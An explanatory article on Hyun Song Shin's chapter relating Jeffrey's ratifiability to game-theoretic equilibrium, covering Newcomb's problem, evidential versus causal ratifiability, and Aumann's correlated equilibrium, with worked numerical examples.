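# Hyun Song Shin on two notions of ratifiability and equilibrium in games

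## Jeffrey's ratifiability and the question Shin took up

"Two Notions of Ratifiability and Equilibrium in Games" is a chapter by Hyun Song Shin, an economic theorist who has been governor of the Bank of Korea since April 2026. It appeared in Bacharach and Hurley's *Foundations of Decision Theory* (1991), a collection of ten studies by economists and philosophers. The chapter connects ratifiability, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced into the theory of individual choice, with equilibrium, the central idea of game theory. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once she has chosen it. An equilibrium is a combination of acts, one for each player, in which no player has a reason to change her own act.

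Judging by the chapter's title and two papers Shin wrote at about the same time, he was asking what Jeffrey's requirement amounts to when an agent is uncertain about other people's choices, and which equilibria result when every player meets it. In *A Reconstruction of Jeffrey's Notion of Ratifiability in Terms of Counterfactual Beliefs* (1991), Shin formalized Jeffrey's notion and obtained the same structure from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be true if the agent acted differently. In *Counterfactuals and a Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1992), he developed a theory of equilibrium from Jeffrey's framework, though he says his theory diverges from the spirit of Jeffrey's.

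Others were working on the same connection. In the 1993 paperback of *Foundations of Decision Theory*, Shin's chapter comes between two by philosophers, "Inductive Deliberation, Admissible Acts and Perfect Equilibrium" by Brian Skyrms and "Ratifiability and Refinements" by William Harper. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Skyrms had also pointed out that the economist Robert Aumann relied on the idea in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) without isolating it or having contact with the philosophical literature.

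### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected value

Jeffrey proposed ratifiability to repair his own theory. In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he advised agents to maximize what he called expected desirability. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and Stability*, describes it as the sum of an act's desirabilities under each possible condition of the world, each weighted by the probability of that condition given the act.

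The words "given the act" matter in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His argument ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Conditional probabilities account for this, because the probability of passing is higher given that he studies than given that he does not.

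But a conditional probability measures evidence, and an act can be evidence for something it cannot cause. The standard illustration is a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one with $1,000 in it. She knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and that the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the forecast was that she would take it alone and nothing if the forecast was that she would take both.

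| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns are states. A state is a way the world might be that the agent's act does not causally influence, and nothing the agent does now can change a forecast that the predictor has already made. Write K for a state, P for the agent's probabilities and v(A, K) for the value of doing act A in state K. There are then two ways to average over the columns:

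V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · v(A, K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · v(A, K)

where each sum runs over all the states. V(A) is the evidential expected value of the act, which weights each state by its probability given A. U(A) is its causal expected utility, which weights each state by the probability it has whatever the agent does. The letters go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 worked out a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter six years earlier. On their reading V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

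Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. Then

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and evidential expected value favours one box by a very wide margin. It would do so even with a far worse predictor: anything above 50.05% accuracy is enough. For U the agent needs a single probability, p, that the predictor forecast one box. Whatever p is,

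U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

so both boxes come out exactly $1,000 ahead. An agent who is evenly torn between the two acts, and therefore puts p at 0.5, gets 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists, who tell the agent to maximize U, reply that the money is already either in the box or not, and that Newcomb's problem is an odd situation that rewards irrational people. The dispute also arises without fanciful predictors. If a medical condition causes both an illness and a pleasant habit, the habit is a sign of the illness but not a cause of it, and V counts against the habit merely because it is a sign.

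### Choosing for the person who has chosen

Jeffrey came to agree with the causal theorists about these cases. According to Skyrms, examples like Newcomb's persuaded him that the act with the highest evidential expected value, V, is not always the one to choose. But he did not want to adopt the obvious remedy of replacing V with the causal theorists' U.

His reluctance had to do with how he had built the theory. Leonard Savage's 1954 account of rational choice, the standard one at the time, keeps acts, states and consequences apart. Jeffrey dropped those distinctions. In his framework, as Shin describes it, the agent's act is as much a part of the description of the world as anything else, and choosing an act means making a certain proposition true. One set of probabilities covers everything, including acts, and the theory needs no causal notions; a late section of the book is titled "Our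 Theory Is Noncausal". U, on the other hand, makes sense only after someone has separated the facts that the act can influence from those it cannot. Some theorists distrust any principle of choice that relies on this separation, because they know of no way to define causation in terms of what people can observe.

So Jeffrey looked for a repair that used only the agent's own probabilities. In the second edition of 1983, he put it "romantically" as a maxim: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen" (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*). The agent should suppose that she has finally decided on an act, take on the beliefs she would then have, and ask whether the act is still at least as good as every alternative. If it is, the act is ratifiable.

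To apply the test to Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has settled on one box and now thinks it 90% likely that the million is there. Given those beliefs, one box is worth $900,000, but both boxes would be worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000, or $901,000. She wishes she had decided otherwise, so taking one box is not ratifiable. Now suppose she has settled on both boxes and thinks it only 10% likely that the million is there. This is bad news, but it gives her no reason to switch.

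| What the agent has settled on | Chance of the million | Worth of one box | Worth of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act, so Jeffrey reaches the causal theorist's answer without mentioning causes. The evidential values computed earlier are still on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right. The old rule compares those values, $900,000 and $101,000, which rest on different beliefs, whereas the test for ratifiability compares acts only within a row.

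That comparison uses one probability for the million in each row, whichever act the agent goes on to perform. Jeffrey distinguished the decision, which is settling on an act, from the performance, which is carrying it out. Using a single probability depends on his assumption that once the agent knows her decision, her performance gives her no further information about the state of the world. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes this as the belief that knowledge of the choice screens off any misleading correlation between act and state. Critics attacked the assumption, and Jeffrey changed his mind. According to Sobel, Jeffrey still trusted the repair in 1981, but the second edition credits it with the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the bothersome cases. Sobel suspects that the parenthesis was a last-minute insertion.

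Jeffrey also stated the idea of ratifiability only informally and never defined it precisely within his system. Skyrms offers his own definition only as one way of making it exact. Some philosophers doubted that trying to define it precisely was worthwhile. In 1985 Rabinowicz thought that the stability of a choice should carry at least some weight, but in 1988 he argued that it gives an agent no reason for or against anything.

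### Games, Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

A game in strategic form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. Bonanno stresses in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that this definition covers what the players can do and what they want, but not what they believe. Judging whether a player's choice is rational requires adding those beliefs.

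Jeffrey himself applied ratifiability to a game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each confess or keep silent. The table gives one prisoner's payoffs as negative years in prison; the other's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Other confesses | Other keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | −4 | 0 |
| **Keep silent** | −10 | −1 |

If the two prisoners are so alike that each regards his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, the game is a version of Newcomb's problem. Silence has an evidential expected value close to −1 and confession one close to −4, so the 1965 rule recommends silence. But a prisoner who has settled on silence, and so expects the other to stay silent, would do better to confess and go free. A prisoner who has settled on confessing expects the other to confess too, and would rather confess and serve four years than stay silent and serve ten. On Jeffrey's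 assumption about decision and performance, only confession is ratifiable.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, each of which is a best reply to the others. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both players confess. A strategy may also be a mixed act, which leaves the choice among simple acts to a chance device with set probabilities. It is harder to explain why rational people should end up in a Nash equilibrium than to define one. Aumann described the difficulty as circular, since one player has reason to play her part only if she expects the other to play his, and he has reason to play his only if he expects her to play hers.

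A correlated equilibrium doesn't require the players' acts to be independent. It is a probability distribution over combinations of acts such that a player who learns only her own part has no reason to deviate from it if the others keep to theirs. A referee could implement it by drawing a combination at random from this distribution, which everyone knows, and privately telling each player her part.

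Aumann illustrates the difference with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, both drivers randomize, and each can expect 4⅔. Suppose the referee draws each of the three combinations other than the crash with probability one third. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so going straight yields 7 and swerving yields 6. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving yields 4 on average and going straight yields 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each can expect 5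 before the draw, which no mixture of the Nash equilibria can give to both.

### An equilibrium of one

Skyrms calls ratifiability an equilibrium concept for individual decision making. Under an ordinary rule of maximization, the agent ranks the acts by her current beliefs and takes the top one. A ratifiable act is best according to the beliefs that choosing it would give her, so the act and the beliefs have to fit each other, much as strategies do in a Nash equilibrium.

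Newcomb's problem becomes a game if one treats the predictor as a second player who cares only about being right. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the agent takes both boxes and the predictor forecasts that she will. If she took one box and the predictor forecast one, she would gain $1,000 by switching to both, so that combination is not an equilibrium. Taking both boxes is also the act that passed Jeffrey's test. Just as some games have no equilibrium without mixed acts, some decision problems have no ratifiable act. An example is Death in Damascus, a story whose hero believes that Death will be waiting in whichever city he picks.

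Ratifiability resembles correlated equilibrium even more closely. Aumann derived correlated equilibrium from the assumption that all players are known to maximize expected utility. A driver in Chicken who is told to swerve revises her beliefs about the other driver and checks whether swerving is still the better act. Jeffrey's agent does the same when she supposes that she has made up her mind, except that her own decision takes the place of the instruction.

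## Shin's two notions of ratifiability

Skyrms lists Shin's chapter twice in his guide to the literature, once among discussions of what it means to give an agent probabilities for her own acts, and once among works on the significance of ratifiability. He does not report Shin's definitions, so the two notions described here are a reconstruction from the surrounding literature, and Shin may have drawn the distinction differently. Others were separating these two notions at the time. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) defined ratifiability and noted that Jeffrey's definition was different. Rabinowicz called Harper's notion "stability".

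Both notions start from Jeffrey's idea that an agent should judge her options by the beliefs she would have once she had chosen. They differ over how she should assess the options she has turned down. Suppose she has settled on A and is comparing it with B. Under what one can call evidential ratifiability, she asks what she would expect to find if she turned out to do B after all. Under causal ratifiability, she keeps the beliefs about the world that settling on A has given her and asks what doing B in that world would bring.

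### Deciding on one act and performing another

Jeffrey's own version is the evidential one. Write A* for the decision to do A. In Sobel's formalization, the agent conditions all her probabilities on A*, and then works out the evidential expected value of each performance in the usual way:

V(B | A*) = Σ P(K | B and A*) · v(B, K)

A is evidentially ratifiable if V(A | A*) ≥ V(B | A*) for every alternative B. Each performance has its own probabilities for the states, just as each act did under Jeffrey's 1965 rule. The only change is that the agent now takes her decision as given.

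To compare the evidential values of A and B on the supposition that she has decided on A, an agent must leave some chance that she will not do A. The conditional probability P(K | B) is the ratio of P(K and B) to P(B), and if she is certain that she will do A, P(B) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Skyrms remarks that putting V in place of U in his own definition "would produce nonsense" for this reason. Jeffrey gave examples of what might prevent the agent from doing what she has decided. She might die or have a cerebral haemorrhage, or someone might secretly give her sodium pentothal and set her confessing when she had decided not to. Changing her mind does not count, because the decision she is supposing is her final one.

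Sobel counts only one new primitive in this version, the non-causal notion of a decision as distinct from an action and prior to it. The agent does not have to pick out the right states, because evidential expected value is the same however she divides up the possibilities. K can therefore range over any partition, meaning any list of possibilities exactly one of which is true.

### Holding the states fixed

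Harper and Skyrms define ratifiability with causal expected utility instead:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · v(B, K)

A is causally ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. The probabilities in the sum are conditional on A, the act the agent has settled on, and stay the same whichever B she considers. She never conditions on B, so she doesn't need to imagine that something might stop her from doing A. When B is A itself, the formula is the same as the one for V(A), so U(A | A) = V(A). An act's evidential expected value is therefore the correct value to use for the act being tested, but not for the alternatives.

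Harper illustrates the definition with a game in which the row player is sure that the column player will make the best reply to whatever she chooses. Her payoff is listed first.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **A2** | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

The best reply to A1 is B1 and the best reply to A2 is B2, so V(A1) is 3 and V(A2) is 2. Evidential expected value therefore favours A1. But if she settles on A1, she expects B1, so U(A1 | A1) is 3 and U(A2 | A1) is 10, and A1 fails. If she settles on A2, she expects B2, so U(A2 | A2) is 2 and U(A1 | A2) is 0, and A2 passes.

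According to Harper, strategic reasoning mixes two kinds of hypothetical thinking. When the row player supposes that she will choose A1, she reasons backwards from her choice to what the other player must have anticipated, and concludes that he is playing B1. Philosophers call this backtracking. When she then considers A2 as an alternative, she must hold B1 fixed rather than backtrack again, even though she is certain that A2 and B1 will never occur together.

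Skyrms gives a good argument for caring about causal ratifiability in particular. He considers an agent whose beliefs shift as she deliberates until she is certain of doing A. He proves that if A is causally ratifiable throughout some final stretch of the deliberation, and the probabilities of the states given each act change continuously, then A has the highest causal expected utility when she acts. At that moment A has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing and U(B | A) equals U(B). If some act B were better then, continuity would make U(B | A) higher than U(A | A) slightly earlier too, when A was assumed to be ratifiable. The result requires A to be ratifiable throughout the final stretch because an act that is ratifiable at the start can stop being so during deliberation.

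### A prisoner's dilemma against a clone

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey reported a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which the two notions give different results. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Whatever might keep her from carrying out her decision is likely to affect the clone in the same way, so even after she has decided, her performance is still evidence about the clone's.

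The numbers here are only an illustration. The table gives the agent's payoffs, this time as gains.

| | Clone cooperates | Clone defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that the agent has decided to cooperate and that, even so, the clone's performance will match her own 90% of the time. To test for evidential ratifiability, she uses different probabilities for each performance:

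V(cooperate | decided to cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

V(defect | decided to cooperate) = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

Cooperating passes. To test for causal ratifiability, she holds the probability that the clone cooperates at 0.9 throughout:

U(cooperate | cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

U(defect | cooperate) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

Cooperating fails. If the match is just as close after a decision to defect, the verdicts on defecting are the other way round.

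| Act under test | Notion | Worth of cooperating | Worth of defecting | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Evidential | 2.7 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Cooperate | Causal | 2.7 | 4.6 | No |
| Defect | Evidential | 2.7 | 1.4 | No |
| Defect | Causal | 0.3 | 1.4 | Yes |

With these payoffs, cooperating is evidentially ratifiable if the performances match at least five times in seven. It is not causally ratifiable at any match rate, because defecting has a higher payoff whatever the clone does.

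Jeffrey was sure that confessing (defecting) was still the right choice, so he took van Fraassen's case to count against his own doctrine. Skyrms explains that the doctrine fails here because a misleading correlation, like the one in Newcomb's problem, can survive the agent's decision if she is not certain to do what she has selected. Jeffrey could not simply rule out that uncertainty, because he needed it to compare evidential values after a decision.

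The clone also helps show why causal ratifiability needs a prior division into acts and states. Suppose the agent instead treated "the clone does what I do" and "the clone does the opposite" as the states. Given that she cooperates, the clone matches her with probability 0.9. The formula for U(B | A) would then give 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting, so cooperating would now pass the causal test.

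Her mistake is to treat match and mismatch as states, when they are partly up to her. If the clone is going to cooperate, she produces a match by cooperating and a mismatch by defecting. She can't discover this by inspecting her probabilities, so she has to judge what her act can influence. Skyrms says the agent needs such judgment both to identify the acts in her power, which Jeffrey's theory already required, and to identify states that she can't influence and that, together with the acts, determine the payoffs. Savage's framework separates acts from states but has no probabilities for states given acts, so neither his framework nor Jeffrey's is enough on its own.

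In a game, this causal judgment is easy to make. Harper concedes that causal decision theory has relied on some "apparently spooky apparatus", but points out that the other player's strategies can serve as the states. A game in strategic form is defined so that the players choose independently, and this holds even if one player's choice provides evidence about another's.

Sobel doubts that the clone case is plausible. The agent is nearly certain to do what she decides, so only something like a haemorrhage could stop her, and she has little reason to think that the clone would have a haemorrhage if and only if she did. Sobel thinks that a merely possible case is enough to refute Jeffrey's doctrine, but he also offers a more natural one.

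In Sobel's story, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for him to notice, if and only if there is some left. And he is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if this signal influences him. Going to the lobby would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying in his seat would be bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none.

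Suppose he has decided to stay. If he then learned that he was going after all, he would take it as a sign that the signal had worked on him and that there was popcorn in the lobby. Given the decision to stay, going therefore has the higher evidential value, so staying is not evidentially ratifiable. Going is evidentially ratifiable, because deciding to go would make him nearly sure that there was popcorn. Yet he is nearly sure that there is none, so the only sensible thing is to stay. Causal ratifiability does better here. If he has decided to stay and holds fixed his belief that there is no popcorn, going would be very bad, so staying is causally ratifiable. Going is also causally ratifiable, so he still needs a further reason to prefer staying.

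### Shin's theory of counterfactual beliefs

The two notions agree if two conditions hold. The agent's performance must tell her nothing more about the states once she knows her decision, so that P(K | B and A*) = P(K | A*) for every B. And deciding on A must tell her as much about the states as doing A would, so that P(K | A*) = P(K | A). Substituting these into the formula for V(B | A*) gives

V(B | A*) = Σ P(K | A) · v(B, K) = U(B | A)

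and the evidential and causal tests become the same test. If the agent nearly always does what she decides, she can more or less take the second condition for granted. The first is Jeffrey's assumption that the decision screens off the performance, and it is the one that fails for the clone.

In Shin's companion paper of 1991, counterfactual beliefs lead "more directly" to the structure of Jeffrey's notion. An agent who has chosen A can evaluate B by her beliefs about what would be the case if she did B, without supposing that she has decided on A and somehow performed B. Shin drew on the theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, these theories make "if she did B, then K would be the case" true if K holds in those situations where she does B that are most like the actual one.

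Shin concluded that Bayesian and causal decision theory coincide, given the right formalizations and certain restrictions on beliefs. By "Bayesian" he presumably means Jeffrey's theory, since Jeffrey called his own rule the Bayesian principle. Screening off is the obvious candidate for such a restriction. Shin cites Reinhard Selten's 1975 paper on perfect equilibrium, in which players have a small chance of playing a strategy they did not intend. They make these mistakes independently of one another, so a player who slips learns nothing about the others. One guess is that Shin modelled the gap between decision and performance on these mistakes, which would have given him the restriction he needed.

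Some restriction does seem necessary. Skyrms asked whether deliberation alone could bring the two theories into agreement by the time the agent acts, and proved that it could not do so from every starting point. In his example, a nice demon predicts the agent's choice and arranges a reward if the prediction is right, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon is right, although she begins by thinking it 90% likely that she will choose the first act. She can't come to doubt the demon as she deliberates without exposing herself to a set of bets she is sure to lose.

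Throughout her deliberation, the evidential values of the two acts are therefore 1 and 2. If she settles on the first act, its causal expected utility is 1 and that of the second is 0, because the demon has already arranged to reward the first, so the two theories rank the acts in opposite orders. Skyrms allows that someone could reply that a rational agent must not start with such beliefs. That would also be a restriction on beliefs, though a less innocuous one than screening off.

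Shin's 1992 chapter "Counterfactuals and a Theory of Equilibrium in Games" places an explicit restriction on the counterfactuals a player uses to evaluate her choices. Skyrms, citing a version that Shin read at a workshop in Italy in 1989, recommended it for its account of what makes these counterfactuals true. Shin gives each player a space of subjective states. Each state consists of the player's beliefs about her own choice, of which she is certain, and a probability distribution over the others' choices, so these states differ from those in the formulas above. He then defines a distance between subjective states. If a player is choosing A, the nearest state in which she chooses B is the one where her beliefs about the other players are the same. She evaluates "if I chose B" by her payoff in that state.

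In the clone case, this means that a player who cooperates and gives the clone a 90% chance of cooperating should compare her situation with one in which she defects and still gives him a 90% chance of cooperating. The point she would reach by backtracking, at which she defects and gives him a 10% chance, is further away. She therefore compares 2.7 with 4.6, as in the test for causal ratifiability. Shin's main result is that a player is rational by this measure of distance if and only if she is rational in Aumann's sense, meaning that no other strategy would do better given her beliefs.

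Jeffrey hoped to derive the independence from the agent's own probabilities, but Shin assumes it as an axiom about which situations are closest. Without an axiom of this kind, counterfactual beliefs might not differ from conditional probabilities at all. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues that an agent's degrees of belief in counterfactuals about her own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once we account for her updating on the act. This is unsurprising for the act she performs, since U(A | A) = V(A), but Shin's axiom allows counterfactual beliefs and evidential probabilities to differ for the acts she rejects.

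The axiom is reasonable if the players choose independently. It would be a mistake for a player whose opponent is a computer that receives her choice as input and copies it, because the computer would cooperate if she did. A more general objection is that Shin's players are certain of what they will choose. As Skyrms notes, Wolfgang Spohn argued against giving an agent any probabilities for her own acts. His objection would apply to both notions of ratifiability, because both rely on such probabilities.

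## How ratifiable choice leads to correlated and Nash equilibrium

Spohn's objection is easier to answer in a game than in a solitary decision. Even if a player has no use for probabilities about her own acts, the other players don't know what she will do, and she has to consider what they expect of her. Aumann therefore models a game from the point of view of an outside observer, for whom each player's act is an uncertain fact about the world. He proves that rational players are in a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior, meaning that they all share one probability distribution before they receive private information. Skyrms restates the argument so that ratifiability links rationality to equilibrium.

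Skyrms cites Shin's chapter but does not report which equilibrium Shin derived from each notion, so the argument below is Aumann's and Skyrms's, which uses causal ratifiability. Shin's argument may have been similar, since his companion paper of 1991 cites the article in which Aumann proved his theorem.

### An agent who knows she will be rational

Skyrms considers an agent who has not yet decided what to do and is about to receive some information. He calls this an experiment, but it could be "just sitting and thinking". The experiment has finitely many possible results, each with a positive probability. The agent will update on the result and then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility. She knows all this in advance, including which act each result would lead her to choose and how she would break a tie. Skyrms's lemma is that she is then already certain to choose an act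 that is ratifiable by her present beliefs.

To see why, suppose she learned only that she was going to do A. This would amount to learning that she had received one of the results that lead her to choose A. If e stands for such a result, then for any act B

U(B | A) = Σ P(e | A) · U(B | e)

where the sum runs over the results that lead to A. After each of these results A is at least as good as B, since otherwise she would not choose it. So U(A | e) ≥ U(B | e) in every term, and averaging with the same weights preserves the order. Hence U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A), and A is ratifiable. An act that is not ratifiable must have probability zero.

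In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver gets 6 if both swerve, 2 if only she swerves, 7 if only the other driver swerves, and 0 if they crash. Suppose she is about to see the other driver's face.

| His face | Chance that he swerves | Worth of swerving | Worth of going straight | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | Swerve |
| Uneasy | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | Swerve |
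| Frightened | 0.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | Straight |

If a determined face and an uneasy one are equally likely, the chance that he swerves, given that she will, is 0.4. Swerving is then worth 3.6 to her and going straight 2.8, so swerving is ratifiable. Her act is evidence about his only because it reflects what she has seen. Aumann makes the same point about his model, in which a player "is not really conditioning on his choice" but on the information that leads him to it.

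Skyrms shows that the lemma's assumptions are much stronger than they look. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act. An agent who knows she will maximize causal expected utility must therefore be certain from the start that she will take both. The evidential expected value of taking one box is then undefined, so V and U can't conflict. In a problem with no ratifiable act, no agent can satisfy the assumptions.

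### From ratifiable acts to correlated equilibrium

In a game, the states that matter to a player are the combinations of acts open to the others. Suppose the lemma applies to every player. Each is then sure to choose a ratifiable act, and would have no reason to deviate if told privately which one. Skyrms concludes that the players are in a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each may have her own probabilities. If they also share a prior, the equilibrium is objective, the ordinary kind of correlated equilibrium.

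Aumann's theorem gives the same result in a slightly different form. He starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each specifying what every player does. The players share a prior over these worlds, and each has some private information about which one is actual. If every player's act maximizes her expected payoff, given her information, in every world, then the probabilities of the combinations of acts form a correlated equilibrium. The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines and relies on the same averaging as Skyrms's lemma.

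The connection with ratifiability is exact. For two players, Aumann shows that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if and only if each player's acts satisfy

Σ P(A and K) · [v(A, K) − v(B, K)] ≥ 0

for every pair of acts A and B, where the sum runs over the other player's acts K. If A has a positive probability, dividing by P(A) turns this into U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A). A distribution that the players share is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when every act that a player might perform is causally ratifiable. Aumann also proves the converse of his theorem, that rational players with suitable information could arrive at any given correlated equilibrium.

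The referee's distribution for Chicken, which gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the crash, passes this test because both acts are ratifiable. A driver who has settled on swerving expects 4 from swerving and only 3.5 from going straight, since the other driver is then only 50% likely to swerve. A driver who has settled on going straight expects 7 from doing so and 6 from swerving. Under Jeffrey's 1965 rule, the driver would compare the 4 with the 7 and always go straight, even when the driver's information points to swerving and going straight is therefore worth 3.5, not 7.

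Evidential ratifiability leads to the same equilibrium only if a player who knows her decision learns nothing more about the other players from the act she then performs. Without this condition, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma could be evidentially ratifiable for both an agent and her clone. Yet the only correlated equilibrium of that game is for both to defect, because defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does.

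A correlated equilibrium can arise without a referee or collusion between the players. Aumann describes a three-player game in which no Nash equilibrium gives anyone a payoff above 1, while a correlated equilibrium gives all three players 2. The third player is certain that the other two will make matching choices but has no idea which. He might know, for example, that they went to the same business school but not what it teaches.

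### What Nash equilibrium adds

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, identify the extra condition for Nash equilibrium. The common prior must treat the players' acts as independent, so that a player's beliefs about the others stay the same whichever act she chooses. The distribution just described for Chicken violates this condition. Before a driver decides what to do, she thinks the other will swerve with probability 2/3. This probability falls to 1/2 if she decides to swerve and rises to 1 if she decides to go straight.

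If the drivers instead swerve independently, each with probability 2/3, they are in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Each driver is as likely to swerve as before, but their choices are no longer correlated.

| | Correlated equilibrium | Mixed Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| **Only the first driver swerves** | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| **Only the second driver swerves** | 1/3 | 2/9 |
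| **Crash** | 0 | 1/9 |
| **Each driver's expected payoff** | 5 | 4⅔ |

Independence also makes evidential and causal value equal. If P(K | A) = P(K), then V(A) = U(A) for every act A available to a player. Evidential and causal decision theory can therefore disagree about a correlated equilibrium but not about a Nash equilibrium.

Skyrms gives another sufficient condition: the players share a prior, and each already knows what she will do. Because the prior is common, when a player is certain of her own act, the others are certain of it too. Every act is then a best reply to acts that everyone foresees, as in a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

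Rationality guarantees neither condition. Aumann considers mixed Nash equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural", because the players behave as if each knew exactly what the others believed about her. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each driver knows that the other thinks she has a 2/3 chance of swerving. In the correlated equilibrium, a driver who is about to swerve doesn't know what the other expects her to do. He thinks she has a 50% chance of swerving if he is about to swerve too, but he is certain she will swerve if he is about to go straight.

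### How much the common prior does

If the players do not share a prior, ratifiability rules out very little. Aumann shows this with a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The table gives the row player's gains.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only correlated equilibrium is top and left, which gives the row player 1. But suppose both players expect to avoid these acts. Suppose also that, whichever other act he settles on, the row player thinks the result is 2/3 likely to be 9, while the column player thinks it is 2/3 likely to be −9. If the row player settles on centre, he expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3. Top would give him 2 and bottom −3, so centre is ratifiable. The same calculation shows that bottom and the column player's other two acts are ratifiable. Both players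 are therefore choosing ratifiable acts, although each expects to win 3 from the other.

Aumann admits that the common prior is the only part of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach. He defends it by contrasting probabilities with tastes. Nobody can be an expert on what another person should like, but people ask experts for probabilities and criticize one another for wishful thinking. In his view, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

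That defence is disputed. Aumann called equilibrium an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view, but Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that it is not. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that common knowledge of rationality alone leads only to correlated rationalizability, which requires each player's act to be a best reply to some belief about the others that is consistent with their being rational too. In Chicken this rules out neither act, because swerving is the best reply to going straight and vice versa, so two rational drivers may crash.

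Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, justify correlated equilibrium by considering how outsiders could exploit the players. In the game above, an outsider could charge each player 2 to take part. Both would pay, because each expects to win 3, and together they would be certain to lose 4. Nau and McCardle require players to avoid all strategies that expose the group to this kind of sure loss, or arbitrage. They prove that the remaining strategies are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. The arbitrage argument is a good reason to object to wildly conflicting beliefs, but the requirement still allows every outcome in Chicken, since even the crash has probability 1/9 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

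### Where the priors come from

A common prior also needs an explanation. In the introduction to *Foundations of Decision Theory*, Bacharach and Hurley call the lack of an independent account of players' priors "a grave lacuna". They argue that in many games the rational acts follow trivially once the priors are given, so a theory that assumes the priors leaves out the difficult part. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) develop this objection in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*. They argue that theorists first identify an equilibrium and then construct the priors that would make it rational, which does not help a player who is still deciding.

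In Chicken, for example, both drivers' acts are ratifiable under the prior that gives 1/3 to each of three outcomes, and also under a prior that gives probability 1 to the first driver going straight and the second swerving. Both sets of beliefs are therefore consistent with rational choice, and ratifiability gives the drivers no reason to adopt one over the other. Aumann doesn't claim that it does. He says his purpose is to record a relationship between rationality and equilibrium, which he compares to the relationship between the motions of two planets. The objection therefore doesn't refute his theorem, but it does count against treating the theorem as advice.

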